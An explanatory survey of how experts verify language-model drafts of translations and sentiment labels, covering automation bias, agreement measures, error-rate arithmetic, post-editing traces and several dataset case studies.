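# Language models as draft annotators: how experts verify model translations and sentiment labels, and what they miss

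## What does it mean for a model to draft and an expert to verify?

Annotation means attaching labels to data so that a model can learn from the labelled examples or researchers can test a model against them. A label may be a category, a score or a marked passage. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, counts sentiment scores, which record how favourable a text is, among the usual kinds. Datasets can also contain translations, but a translator writes a new text instead of choosing from a list. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, call this text production and distinguish it from annotation, though they recommend much the same process for both.

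People used to make most labels from scratch. Now a language model often writes a first version, called the draft (or "pre-annotation" in many papers), and a person, called the reviewer, checks it, then accepts or changes it. An expert reviewer has trained knowledge of the language or the subject. *DALL* (2026), a paper on a labelling system, describes the change in people's role as a move towards validating and correcting. The practice predates language models. In the early 1990s, people corrected a program's grammatical tags for the Penn Treebank, a large corpus of English.

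The finished product is often a gold standard, meaning a set of labels or translations that people treat as correct when training or testing a model. Klie and colleagues collected estimates of how many labels are wrong in some well-known sets, including 6.1% in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a benchmark for finding names in text, and as much as 30% in GoEmotions, a set of emotion labels. Both sets predate drafting by today's language models, so errors in gold standards are not a new problem. Beck points out that performance figures cannot reveal a mistake that runs through both the training data and the test data, because the model learns the mistake and then scores well for repeating it.

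### One item, from source to release

Suppose a company wants English translations of German customer reviews, each with a sentiment score from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). One review of a phone reads: *Akku super, Display schön, aber seit Montag dreimal abgestürzt. Schicke es eventuell zurück.*

Before a model labels the review, the company needs a list of permitted labels and guidelines on when to use each. Guidelines are especially useful for mixed reviews like this one. Suppose the rule is that the score reflects the writer's overall verdict, and that repeated crashes outweigh a nice screen. The right score is then 2.

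The model receives the review and the guidelines and returns a draft. Suppose, to keep the errors easy to spot, that it translates the review as "Great battery, lovely display, but it has crashed three times since Monday. Will eventually send it back" and gives it a score of 4. The English is fluent, but the score is wrong, and so is "eventually", because the German *eventuell* means "possibly".

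An annotation tool then shows the reviewer the source and the draft. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the screen showed a table from a company report, a figure described as correct "according to the AI", and a choice between "Correct" and "Incorrect", with the rules printed underneath. Two of the measures defined below come from this experiment. Screens for sentiment or translation can use the same layout. The reviewer accepts the draft or changes it. Changing a score takes a click or two, while changing a translation means rewriting part of it, which translators call post-editing.

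Some items get a second check. Another person may inspect a sample or mark every answer right or wrong. If two people disagree about the phone review, somebody has to settle it, which is called adjudication. A further expert can decide, or the team can take a majority vote, which Klie and colleagues found to be the usual method in published datasets. Voting works well for scores but hardly suits translations, because two good translators will rarely write the same sentence. A senior translator normally has to pick one version or combine them.

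Klie and colleagues advise teams to work in batches, so they can evaluate each batch and send back a poor one before starting the next. They also urge teams to inspect part of the finished dataset and publish its error rate, the number of errors found divided by the number of items inspected. The team then releases the dataset, in which the phone review is one row among thousands. That row doesn't have to show that a model wrote the first version or how long the reviewer spent on it.

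### Without a draft, and without a reviewer

In blind annotation, the person gets the German text and an empty box. This takes longer, but the model can't influence the person's answer, so comparing the two is meaningful. Some projects use a model and still keep this independence. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what multilingual texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgement. The output then helped catch omissions. For example, the annotators had missed that an Italian remark about a dish not looking vegetarian was a sign of a vegetarian speaker. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a person and a model each label the whole dataset, and a judge resolves their disagreements without knowing which of them produced each label.

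*OLAF* (2025), a framework for software engineering research, lists six common ways of using a language model for annotation. They range from having people validate the model's labels where it is uncertain to fully automatic labelling, which involves no person.

There is a serious case for handing annotation over to models entirely. According to the literature review in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), language models match or beat crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, on many fairly objective kinds of labelling. *DALL* calls fully automatic labels often unreliable, but part of its evidence concerns GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and those results don't establish how reliable 2026 models are. A stronger reason to keep people involved is that a team cannot know the error rate of its labels without an independent check, however good the model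 is.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement, notes that model judgements now equal or exceed human reliability on several aspects of text quality, and concludes that human annotations "can no longer serve as an unquestioned gold standard". An expert who verifies drafts can therefore make them worse as well as better.

### Automation bias and anchoring

One reviewer sees the score of 4 for the crashing phone, notices the words "great" and "lovely", and accepts the score, even though the crashes are described on the same screen. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it adequately against other evidence.

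A more careful reviewer reads to the end, decides that 4 is too high, and lowers it to 3. She would have given the review a 2 if she had seen it without a score. She did check the score, but having already seen it pulled her judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring.

The idea of automation bias came from research on aviation and health care. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as with the accepted 4. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not detect it, as when a reviewer doesn't notice that the model left out a label.

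Papers on annotation do not always distinguish anchoring from automation bias. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) uses "anchoring" for annotators deferring to the model's suggestion, while *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) calls the uncritical adoption of a suggestion "automation bias", and the two may well mean the same behaviour. The distinction is still useful because the traces in the data differ. A hasty reviewer leaves the model's 4 unchanged, while an anchored reviewer edits it, which looks like proof of a careful check.

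### Agreement between annotators

Teams often judge their labels by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people labelling the same items give the same answer. The plain version is a percentage. It flatters lopsided data: if nearly all reviews are positive, two people who click "positive" most of the time will agree a great deal without much reading. Cohen's kappa, the commonest correction, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

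κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two annotators each label 90 of 100 reviews positive and 10 negative, and they agree on 90 reviews in total, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For a five-point scale, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing answers.

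High agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently, but not that they apply it correctly, as both James and Klie et al. insist. Beck warns that when several annotators see the same draft, agreement may overstate quality because the draft has influenced all of them. In the extreme case, two reviewers who accept every draft unread have a kappa of 1 (provided the drafts use more than one label), even though their data contain every error the model made.

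### What a review removes and what it adds

Each draft is right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or changes it, so a review has four possible outcomes for each draft. Telling them apart requires someone to judge which drafts are wrong, and with sentiment that is sometimes a matter of opinion. Klie and colleagues argue that it is often much easier to tell that a label is incorrect than to name the single true one. For ambiguous items, they would ask only whether the label makes sense at all.

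Beck and colleagues define two error rates for the reviewer. The undercorrection rate, u, is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer accepts. The overcorrection rate, o, is the share of right drafts that the reviewer wrongly changes. Automation bias raises u, and excessive distrust of machines, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, can raise o.

Here are the results for 1,000 drafts if 10% are wrong, u is 30% and o is 5%. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

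| | Draft right (900) | Draft wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 855 stay right | 30 stay wrong (undercorrection) |
| Reviewer changes | 45 become wrong (overcorrection) | 70 become right |

With e for the share of drafts that are wrong, the error rate after review is

e·u + (1 − e)·o

or 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.075. The review leaves 30 old errors and makes 45 new ones, 7.5% in all. That is a modest return for reading a thousand items. More than half of the remaining errors are the reviewer's own work, even though 5% sounds like a small rate, because it applies to nine times as many drafts. Nor would the edit history give much away. It would show 115 changes, which looks industrious, and 45 of them did damage.

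By the same formula, a review lowers the error rate only if e is greater than o / (1 − u + o), which is about 6.7% for this reviewer. If the same person reviews a thousand drafts of which 2% are wrong, the 20 errors become 55, of which the reviewer missed 6 and introduced 49. This assumes that u and o stay the same as the drafts improve, and they may not. Still, better models do not automatically lead to more accurate verified data, and the rate of needless changes matters more as the drafts get better.

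The formula also assumes that every wrong draft becomes right once the reviewer changes it. That is always true with only two labels. On a five-point scale, a reviewer can replace one wrong label with another, as the one who moved the phone from 4 to 3 did, and a translator can fix "eventually" but introduce a new mistake later in the sentence. If w is the share of changed wrong drafts that are still wrong, the formula needs an extra term, e·(1 − u)·w. When w is 10%, 7 of the 70 changed drafts remain wrong, and the total rises from 75 errors to 82, or 8.2%.

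Translations also need some care when the draft is right. A translator who changes "lovely display" to "beautiful screen" has replaced one right translation with another. The change took time, but it is not an error and does not belong in o. Beck and colleagues could count every rejection of a right draft as an overcorrection because each of their items had a single correct answer, but a sentence usually has several good translations.

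## How are model translations turned into verified data?

Most projects that verify model translations work in stages. Someone chooses the source texts, a model drafts the translations, a native speaker post-edits them, and in more careful projects a second person checks the corrections. Any of these stages, including the choice of source texts, can add errors as well as remove them.

### Choosing the source text

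A mistake in the source usually reaches the translation. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found a question in ARC, a set of school science questions, that says "terrestrial plants" where it should say "terrestrial planets". The German version repeats the mistake with *terrestrische Pflanzen* ("terrestrial plants"). A reviewer who compares the two will find nothing to correct, because the translation is faithful.

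Other source texts work in English but not in some other languages. More than 350 researchers built *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning. For one part of it, two English speakers wrote 109 questions meant to be as free of local culture as possible. Gemini models translated them into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the drafts and checked that each question still had the same right answer. Six questions had to be dropped in every language. One involved melting and dissolving sugar, and at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. Two more had to be dropped in Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria, because it has no words for north, south, east and west. Urhobo has words for only three colours, but the translator could borrow words for blue and yellow. Post-editing cannot fix a question that loses its point in the target language, though the post-editor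 is often the person who discovers the problem.

The source language matters too, and English is not always the best choice. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project covering 1,600 languages, explains that in many small language communities, older people speak the language best, and their second language is the country's official language. Younger people are more likely to know English but speak the community's language less well, so a project that insists on English may end up with the weaker speakers. For Mískito or K'iche', both spoken in Central America, translating from Spanish can make more sense.

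English also leaves out information that other languages require. The word "you" doesn't show whether the speaker is addressing one person or several, a man or a woman, a friend or a judge. Alastruey and colleagues gave their translators whole paragraphs, with notes on the setting, the people, the register and the tone. A reviewer of a machine draft needs the same notes, perhaps more urgently, because the draft already reflects one reading of "you" and the sentence is fluent even when that reading is wrong.

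Sometimes a corrected draft becomes the source for the next draft. Part of the news section in *EnSiTa* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in English, Sinhala and Tamil, started from Sinhala articles. Google Translate translated these into English, and translators post-edited the output. A machine then translated the corrected English into Tamil, and translators post-edited that too. The second translator had no obvious way to notice something the first had missed, unless they also read the Sinhala.

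### From draft to corrected text

*TLUE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a Tibetan benchmark of 22,963 questions built from two existing test sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, drafted the translations. A rule-based filter then dealt with faulty syntax and structure, saving expert time on errors a program can find. Two specialists in Tibetan and a team of five annotators, paid 28 dollars an hour, corrected the language. Finally, subject experts checked the legal, medical and scientific questions. A language expert may not know whether a medical question names the right drug, even if the Tibetan is good.

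If the seven language reviewers split the questions evenly, each reviewed about 3,300 of them, along with all the answer options.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drafted the knowledge questions, also scored highest when Gao and colleagues tested a range of models on them. It got 34 to 36% correct, depending on the scoring method, while most of the others did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Claude may have been the best of the models at Tibetan, which is why the team had chosen it to write the drafts. Its score may also have been higher because the questions were in its own wording. Separating these explanations would require a second version of the test, drafted by another model or by people.

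Ranathunga and colleagues put more of their effort into selecting and training translators. Over three years, more than 110 translators worked on the dataset. The team screened them, showed them a demonstration video and wrote separate guidelines for each subject and language pair. For the health texts, they looked for health professionals or students with translation experience. The most experienced translators became reviewers and gave the others feedback during the work. Some of the drafts were sentence pairs collected automatically from the web rather than output from a translation system the team had run, so the post-editors were correcting translations of unknown origin.

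*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) used a simpler process on a wider range of languages. A language model translated long English texts into 36 locales (a locale is a language as used in a particular place, such as Mexican Spanish). A native speaker then corrected each translation for accuracy, fluency and local usage, and could leave a note. The team kept the English source, the raw draft and the corrected version. Keeping all three takes almost no extra effort, and without them nobody can later study what the reviewers did.

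The notes give some idea of what reviewers spend their time on. Most of the 5,461 notes were too short to classify ("Minor word correction"), but Jangra and de Wynter could sort 1,656 by matching keywords. Of these, about 35% were about fluency or phrasing and only 7% about a mistranslation, such as a Welsh draft that described something crackling as barking. Other edits replaced one correct word with another, such as the northern Welsh word for milk with the southern one, so the review removed fewer errors than the number of edits suggests. The percentages are only a rough guide because most of the notes came from a few locales.

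### Replacing what is culturally foreign

An accurate translation can still describe another culture's way of life. *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) presents short stories, each with a right and a wrong ending, in Javanese and Sundanese, two large regional languages of Indonesia. Google Translate drafted 500 stories in each language from Indonesian originals, which were chosen over English ones because the cultures overlap. A native speaker then corrected the errors and replaced names, buildings and foods with local ones, and a second native speaker checked the result.

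Two native speakers then rated a sample of 50 stories per language. The sample received full marks for coherence and fluency and was rated 100% correct. But the raters found only 18% of the Javanese stories and 14% of the Sundanese ones culturally relevant, compared with 66% and 96%, respectively, of the stories that native speakers had written.

The samples are small, but these gaps are too wide to be due to chance. Changing a character's name and what they eat for lunch doesn't change the plot. One of the stories written from scratch is about *ngarambét*, the weeding of a rice field, and depends on knowing how many days after planting each round takes place. Replacing nouns in a translated story could not have produced it. Pranida and colleagues also had models write new stories from a list of cultural topics. GPT-4o's stories were relevant in 68% of cases in Javanese and 96% in Sundanese,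 about as often as the human ones, though more of them contained mistakes. The cultural content depended on where the story came from, and two rounds of expert checking added little.

Replacement can also cause problems. In a Slovenian version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Thellmann and colleagues found that the translation had changed feet to metres, which made the calculation invalid. Anyone who localises a test item therefore has to solve it again. If every language gets its own foods and customs, scores in different languages also no longer measure quite the same thing. *Global PIQA* deals with this by using translated questions to compare languages and keeping a separate set that people wrote directly in each language.

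### The second reviewer

In the Javanese and Sundanese translations, the second person read the corrected text and fixed any remaining errors. This is the usual arrangement, but a tired second reader can approve everything undetected.

For the stories written from scratch, Pranida and colleagues instead showed the second person each story with its two endings in random order and asked them to choose the right one. If the reviewer chose wrongly, they discarded the story. Of 600 stories in each language, this removed 71 in Javanese and 5 in Sundanese. A reviewer who guessed without reading would be right half the time, but would reject so many good stories that someone would notice. The same check would work for any translated test with a known answer, and it would catch the error with the metres.

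Reviewing translations can also uncover errors in the original text. *Global PIQA* asked contributors to recheck the questions they had written in their own languages while correcting the English translations. They changed 7.3% of the original questions, although a native speaker had already written or checked every one.

### What the amount of editing shows

Jangra and de Wynter kept the drafts, so they could calculate how much the reviewers had changed. They counted the characters that differed between the draft and the corrected version, adjusted for length. The text of their paper reports changes ranging from under 1% in five locales to 33.9% in French. Their detailed table has somewhat different figures, with 36.2% for French and only two locales under 1%. The rows below come from that table.

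| Locale | Translations changed | Characters changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| French | 98% | 36.2% |
| Zulu | 76% | 32.8% |
| German | 92% | 27.0% |
| Quechua | 100% | 3.1% |
| Arabic | 100% | 1.5% |
| Hindi | 85% | 1.1% |
| Kazakh | 24% | 0.5% |

The differences in editing between languages more likely reflect how reviewers understood the job than how good the drafts were. The French texts were edited most and the Kazakh texts least, but the model is very unlikely to have been worst in French and best in Kazakh, since there is much more French text for a model to learn from. Whoever corrected the French rewrote nearly every text heavily, and may in effect have translated it again. Every Arabic text was changed, but only slightly, perhaps by a uniform correction such as punctuation.

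A low edit rate is more worrying than a high one, because it can mean either that the reviewer read an excellent draft carefully or that they skimmed a poor one. Three quarters of the Kazakh drafts went through unchanged, and we can't tell from that figure which happened. A high edit rate is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the drafts were bad or that the reviewer had strong preferences.

The edits in *Global PIQA* make more sense as a measure of draft quality. Correctors changed 12.9% of characters on average, and by far the most in Ekpeye, Idoma and Urhobo. Even the best models get the most questions wrong in a group of languages that includes these three, so the drafts were probably poor. Edit rates alone would not have shown this. A team can use them to notice an unusual reviewer, but somebody then has to look at the translations.

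### Translationese

Even careful reviewers tend to leave translationese, the traces of the source language in a translated text, because it isn't quite an error. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats a classic example. English speakers say "a silly thing happened". The literal Swedish translation, *en fånig sak hände*, is understandable, but a Swede would more naturally say *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened". Human translators write such sentences too, and one does no harm, but a model trained on thousands of them learns Swedish that is not quite how people speak.

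Kunz and colleagues collected 600 lines of film dialogue that an older translation system had translated this way, and an annotator wrote a more natural version of each. They then had GPT-5, a 2025 model, translate the same lines. A second annotator judged GPT-5's version as acceptable as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. The lines were chosen because a machine had translated them poorly, so these figures don't measure GPT-5's general success rate. The remaining faults are easy for reviewers to miss. For example, "You take rest", said kindly to an exhausted person, came out closer to an order. Such shifts in tone can also change the sentiment of a text.

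Post-edited text can also carry traces of the system that wrote the draft. Researchers measure these traces with translation edit rate (TER), the smallest number of edits that turns one translation into another, divided by the number of words in the second. An edit means inserting, deleting or replacing a word, or moving a run of words.

The draft of the phone review from earlier ended "Will eventually send it back". Suppose the reviewer changes this to "May send it back" and leaves the rest. That takes two edits, a replacement and a deletion, and the corrected text has 16 words, so the draft's TER is 2/16, or 0.125. Suppose a newer model then translates the same review as "Superb battery, beautiful screen, but it has crashed three times since Monday. Might return it." This is correct, but it takes six edits to turn it into the reviewer's version, so its TER is 6/16, or 0.375. A lower TER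 is better, so the draft with the mistake scores better than the correct translation when both are measured against the corrected text.

Something similar seems to happen with real data. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used 24,220 English segments with Hindi translations that people had post-edited from the output of older systems. It compared the post-edited text with that output and with new translations of the same segments by a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. The average TER against the post-edited text was 0.426 for the older systems and 0.517 for the newer model. The post-edited text was closer to the older system's draft in 55.3% of segments and closer to the newer model's translation in 23.7%, and the rest were ties. The post-edited text still resembled the draft even though the post-editors had made roughly four changes for every ten words.

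Dhaipule and colleagues reason that if the post-editors had worked independently of the draft, the two distances would be about the same. That is true only if both machines' output is equally close to what a Hindi translator would write unaided, and the study had no group translating from scratch to check this. If such a group's translations had also been closer to the old systems' output, the drafts would not have caused the gap. The newer model also had a style guide in its instructions, which may have moved its vocabulary away from the older, more formal Hindi. And the team had selected these segments because the post-edits changed the style or punctuation in particular ways. Post-editors very plausibly keep most of a draft's wording, since their job is to correct it, but this comparison can't show how much of the gap that explains.

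### When the reference favours the old draft

Problems arise in practice when a team uses post-edited translations as the reference for scoring new systems. Dhaipule and colleagues trained the newer model in several ways and scored the results by resemblance to the post-edited text and by seven quality checks, which cover areas such as accuracy, fluency, terminology and house style. A segment passes only if it passes all seven. The table below shows BLEU, a common score for how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference, and TER, in percent.

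| Version of the newer model | Segments passing all checks | BLEU (higher is closer) | TER (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | baseline | 37.4 | 51.6 |
| Trained to imitate the post-edits | +1.8 points | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| Trained with the StalePO method | +14.9 points | 36.4 | 53.5 |

The StalePO method uses the post-edits as hints about what to avoid rather than as examples to copy. It easily does best on the quality checks but scores below the untrained model on BLEU, which measures resemblance to a reference translation. A team that used only BLEU would have rejected it in favor of the model trained to imitate the post-edits.

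Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the checks, which is a reason for some caution, but professional translators checked 2,000 of the segments and found nearly the same gain, 13.8 points. The definition of "better" is a bigger issue, because much of the improvement comes from following Amazon's style guide. The guide asks for conversational Hindi, including the English word "enter" in Hindi script where the post-editors had used a formal Hindi word. A publisher who wants formal Hindi might well prefer the post-edits. The new version also failed the accuracy check more often, by 5.4 points according to Claude and 3.5 according to the translators. The gain therefore reflects one company's idea of quality, but by that standard the post-edited references would have led the company to the wrong choice.

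### Choosing among several drafts

A reviewer who sees only one draft can hardly avoid its wording, so showing several may help. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, studied a project in which two French speakers post-edited about 6,200 English segments from Wikipedia. For each segment, the screen showed nine drafts from different systems, each labelled with the system's name and an automatic estimate of the draft's quality. The post-editors picked one draft as a starting point and could borrow from the others.

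Marmonier and colleagues conclude that post-editors frequently overrode the automatic scores they were shown when choosing a draft. By average rank, the scores put DeepSeek-R1 fifth of the nine systems, yet its drafts were by far the closest to the finished French, with a TER of 12.4% against 26% or more for all the others. NLLB-3.3B, an older type of translation system, ranked second by the scores but seventh by closeness to the final text.

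The study is good evidence that experts can resist a displayed score, but weak evidence that they judged each draft on its merits. Marmonier and colleagues point out in a footnote that the finished text naturally resembles whichever draft the post-editor started from, so DeepSeek-R1's low TER may show little more than that people often chose its drafts. The system names were also visible, so the two experts may have chosen drafts by the system's reputation instead of the displayed score. Hiding the names for half of the segments would have tested this.

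### What the remaining errors do to test scores

Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much translation errors affect models' scores on translated benchmarks. They had several language models mark errors in questions from three English benchmarks, which the translation service DeepL had translated into other European languages. They then compared how well eight other models answered questions with and without errors, controlling for whether the same model had answered the English original correctly.

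A translation error was associated with a drop of 6 to 8 percentage points in a model's chance of answering correctly, or 6 to 11 points among questions the model had solved in English. GPT-5.2 marked 63% of the translated cases as containing at least one error, so the average score came out about 4 points too low. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed, because the errors affected all of them about equally. A benchmark like this can still show which model is best in Danish, but it is unreliable for the common question of whether a model does worse in Danish than in English.

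The figures are correlations, and a sentence that is hard to translate may also be hard to answer in any language. The comparison with English removes only part of that problem. The error marking is another limitation, because even the marks from GPT-5.2, the best marker, matched those of professional translators only moderately. But the individual cases leave little doubt that some errors change the answer. In a French question about morality, "wrong" was translated as *faux*, which means factually false. In a Danish physics question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. Each error is a single word in an otherwise good sentence, so a reviewer who reads for fluency will miss it.

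### Translating without a machine

The surest way to keep a system's wording out of the data is to forbid machine translation. Ranathunga and colleagues did without it for their test sets, which people translated entirely by hand, but their roughly 200,000 training pairs are post-edited machine translations. This division is sensible. Slight traces of machine phrasing in the training data are acceptable in exchange for a much larger dataset, while in a test set they can favour one of the systems being evaluated. The separation may not be perfect, because the same translators had post-edited machine drafts in each subject before they started on its test set, and could have picked up some of the phrasing.

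The case is stronger for languages that models write badly. Alastruey and colleagues found that many models can understand a small language reasonably well but fail when they have to produce it. The output may look fluent but be unintelligible, or not be in the target language at all. Such a draft saves the translator no work. If traces of it survive into training data, the next model learns its faults, and there is little other text in the language to outweigh them. For 109 such languages, Alastruey and colleagues commissioned professional translations of 605 paragraphs, a collection small enough that paying people to translate every sentence is realistic.

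Translating hundreds of thousands of sentences without machine drafts is usually impractical, and a ban on drafts is difficult to enforce when any translator can open a chatbot in another window. A ban also wouldn't get rid of translationese, since people also follow the source too closely. A project that uses drafts can at least publish them. *Global PIQA* releases the uncorrected machine translations along with the corrected ones and the edit distance for each, so anyone who suspects that a model does well because its output resembles the drafts can check.

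## How are draft sentiment labels checked?

Correcting a sentiment label is quicker than post-editing a translation, but deciding whether the label is wrong can be harder. A wrong drug name in a translation is clearly a mistake, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a lukewarm restaurant review is neutral or slightly negative without either being wrong.

### Polarity, intensity and aspect

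The simplest labels record polarity, which is positive or negative, usually with neutral as a third option. Intensity labels, such as the phone review's score from 1 to 5, record how strong the feeling is. Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, studied film reviews that crowdworkers had scored from 1 to 25. On a scale this fine, someone checking a draft score of 17 has little reason to change it if they would have chosen 15.

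An aspect label records the feeling towards one feature of what is being reviewed. The phone review is positive about the battery and the display and negative about reliability, so it needs three labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of this task on German restaurant reviews. In the easier version, annotators choose a category (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and a polarity. In the harder one, they also mark the exact words that name the feature, so "The soup was cold but the waiter was lovely" would get the labels *soup, food, negative* and *waiter, service, positive*. A reviewer has to check each label in the draft and then reread the sentence for features the model left out.

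Some screens also show the model's written reason for its label. If the model gives the phone review a 4 "because the customer praises the battery and the display", the reviewer can see that it didn't account for the crashes. But a plausible reason can make a wrong label look better supported than it is, and the reviewer has to check the reason too.

### Who wrote what in SentiMaithili

Maithili has about 13.5 million speakers, mostly in the Indian state of Bihar and nearby parts of Nepal. In *SentiMaithili*, Ranjan, Gurve and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 3,221 Maithili sentences, each with a polarity label and a short reason in Maithili. They used a model, but not to draft sentiment labels for experts to check.

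| Part of the dataset | First version | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| Most sentences | Maithili speakers, on social media, in schoolbooks and elsewhere | Corrected them |
| Some sentences | IndicTrans2, a translation model, from English tweets | Corrected them |
| Polarity labels | Three experts, working independently | Wrote them; the majority decided |
| Reasons | ChatGPT | Corrected nearly all of them |

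The experts therefore wrote the labels, while the model drafted the reasons and some of the sentences. The English tweets came from Sentiment140, a collection that already had sentiment labels, and Ranjan and colleagues do not state whether the experts could see those labels. If they could, their annotation of those sentences was not blind.

Kappa between pairs of experts was 0.82 to 0.84. Positive and negative sentences are about equally common, so chance agreement is about 0.5, and a kappa of 0.83 means that two experts disagreed on roughly 8.5% of sentences. With three experts choosing between two labels, this means one expert dissented on about one sentence in eight. The team had already removed neutral and ambiguous sentences, so the experts would probably disagree more on ordinary text. The team also kept only sentences on which at least two labels matched, but this rule could not remove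 anything, because two of the three labels always match when there are only two to choose from.

Ranjan and colleagues report that nearly all of ChatGPT's drafts needed revision, yet in the six examples they print, the reason given for the label always follows the same pattern. It picks out a word, such as "happiness", and says that the word expresses a positive feeling. One of the six sentences, which says that Nayana is very interested in sports, is labeled positive because of the word "interest", though many readers would call it a neutral statement of fact. The same pattern would justify calling "Great, it crashed again" positive because of the word "great". A reviewer who checks only whether the reason fits the label will find nothing wrong in either case.

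### Model labels beside human ones

Donhauser and colleagues had crowdworkers, students, an expert and a language model label 1,000 sentences about restaurants. The language model was Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model from 2025. They then trained other models on each set of labels and tested these models on 924 further sentences that two experts had labelled. The table shows F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missing and extra labels. The two right-hand columns show results for the best model they trained.

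| Who labelled the training sentences | Agreement within the group, harder task | Test score, easier task | Test score, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| One expert | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Who did the labelling made little difference for category and polarity alone, but differences appeared when annotators also had to mark the relevant phrases. Even the two experts who labelled the test sentences had an agreement score of only 72.2 on this harder task. When they revised 48 sentences, they changed only where the marked phrases began and ended. A reviewer of aspect labels can therefore expect to spend more time checking the phrases than the sentiment.

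Gemma's agreement of 90.2 measures how consistent the model is with itself, because the team ran it five times and compared the answers. Its labels were less useful for training than those of students who agreed with each other far less. Some of the students had even misread the guidelines and labelled every unmentioned category as neutral in the easier task.

The expert, a doctoral student, produced their set by reviewing existing human labels. They accepted 1,333, revised 92 and removed 10, so about 7% changed. The tally includes no added labels, which is slightly worrying because missed aspects are a typical fault. The expert had also helped curate the original labels, so they were partly checking familiar work. The result supports reviewing good human labels, but it doesn't show how the same expert would have judged Gemma's.

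Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) found that language models matched experts' labels for 210 Spanish-language news articles more closely than student coders did. Whether a model is good enough depends on the task and which people it would replace.

Comparing labels from several models is one way to avoid checking a model only against itself. In *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR*, Hasan, Rain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and LLaMA 3.3 label Bangla texts separately. They used the majority label, and people then checked the results. The labels were for information retrieval, the field behind search engines, but the texts included idioms, poems and drama, where meaning is indirect, as it often is in expressions of sentiment. They treat agreement between the models as a sign of confidence, not proof, and keep the disagreements for study because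 many were real ambiguities in the text. All three models can still make the same mistake, particularly in a language that makes up little of their training data.

### Where people and a model read a film review differently

Messerschmidt and colleagues compared labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with crowdworkers' scores on about 150,000 sentences and fragments from film reviews, after converting the scores into negative, neutral and positive labels. The model gave the same label as the crowdworkers for 82.6% of the negative texts, 68.0% of the neutral ones and 63.6% of the positive ones. In about 94% of the disagreements, one of the two labels was neutral. The other 2,735 texts, fewer than 2% of the total, had one positive and one negative label.

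Some of GPT-4o's labels were the opposite of the crowdworkers'. It took "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit" as praise. It also labeled "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" as positive, although the praise is for the game. An expert would easily correct both. The crowdworkers made mistakes too. When one reviewer wrote that the only pain the audience will feel is a stomach grumbling for food, they scored it as slightly negative, apparently missing the joke.

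Two of the researchers then judged 457 of these contradictions and sided with the model in 44% of them. They sided with it in 71% of the cases where people had said negative and the model positive, but in only 18% of the reverse cases. The way the team selected texts probably explains part of this gap, because a mild judgement is easier to overrule than a strong one. The team took almost any text that people had labelled negative, including many just below the cut-off for neutral, but only the most strongly positive texts.

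Messerschmidt and colleagues conclude that in some contradictions, the people and the model may both be correct. A documentary "that should shame Americans" might be excellent, but the sentence still expresses anger at its subject. Whether calling a comedy childish counts as criticism depends on the age of the audience. Other contradictions arise because the dataset splits texts into fragments. People labeled "going to win any academy awards" positive, while GPT-4o labeled it negative. The negative label makes sense if the original sentence said that the film was *not* going to win any. Reviewers need to see the whole text, or at least the part the model saw.

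### When more than one label is defensible

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a more detailed scheme for evaluative language. It concludes that a passage can have several plausible answers, and that using language models does not remove the problems people have with the task. It recommends that guidelines state whether to label implied evaluations or only explicit ones. Such a rule settles some cases in advance, as the rule about crashes did for the phone review.

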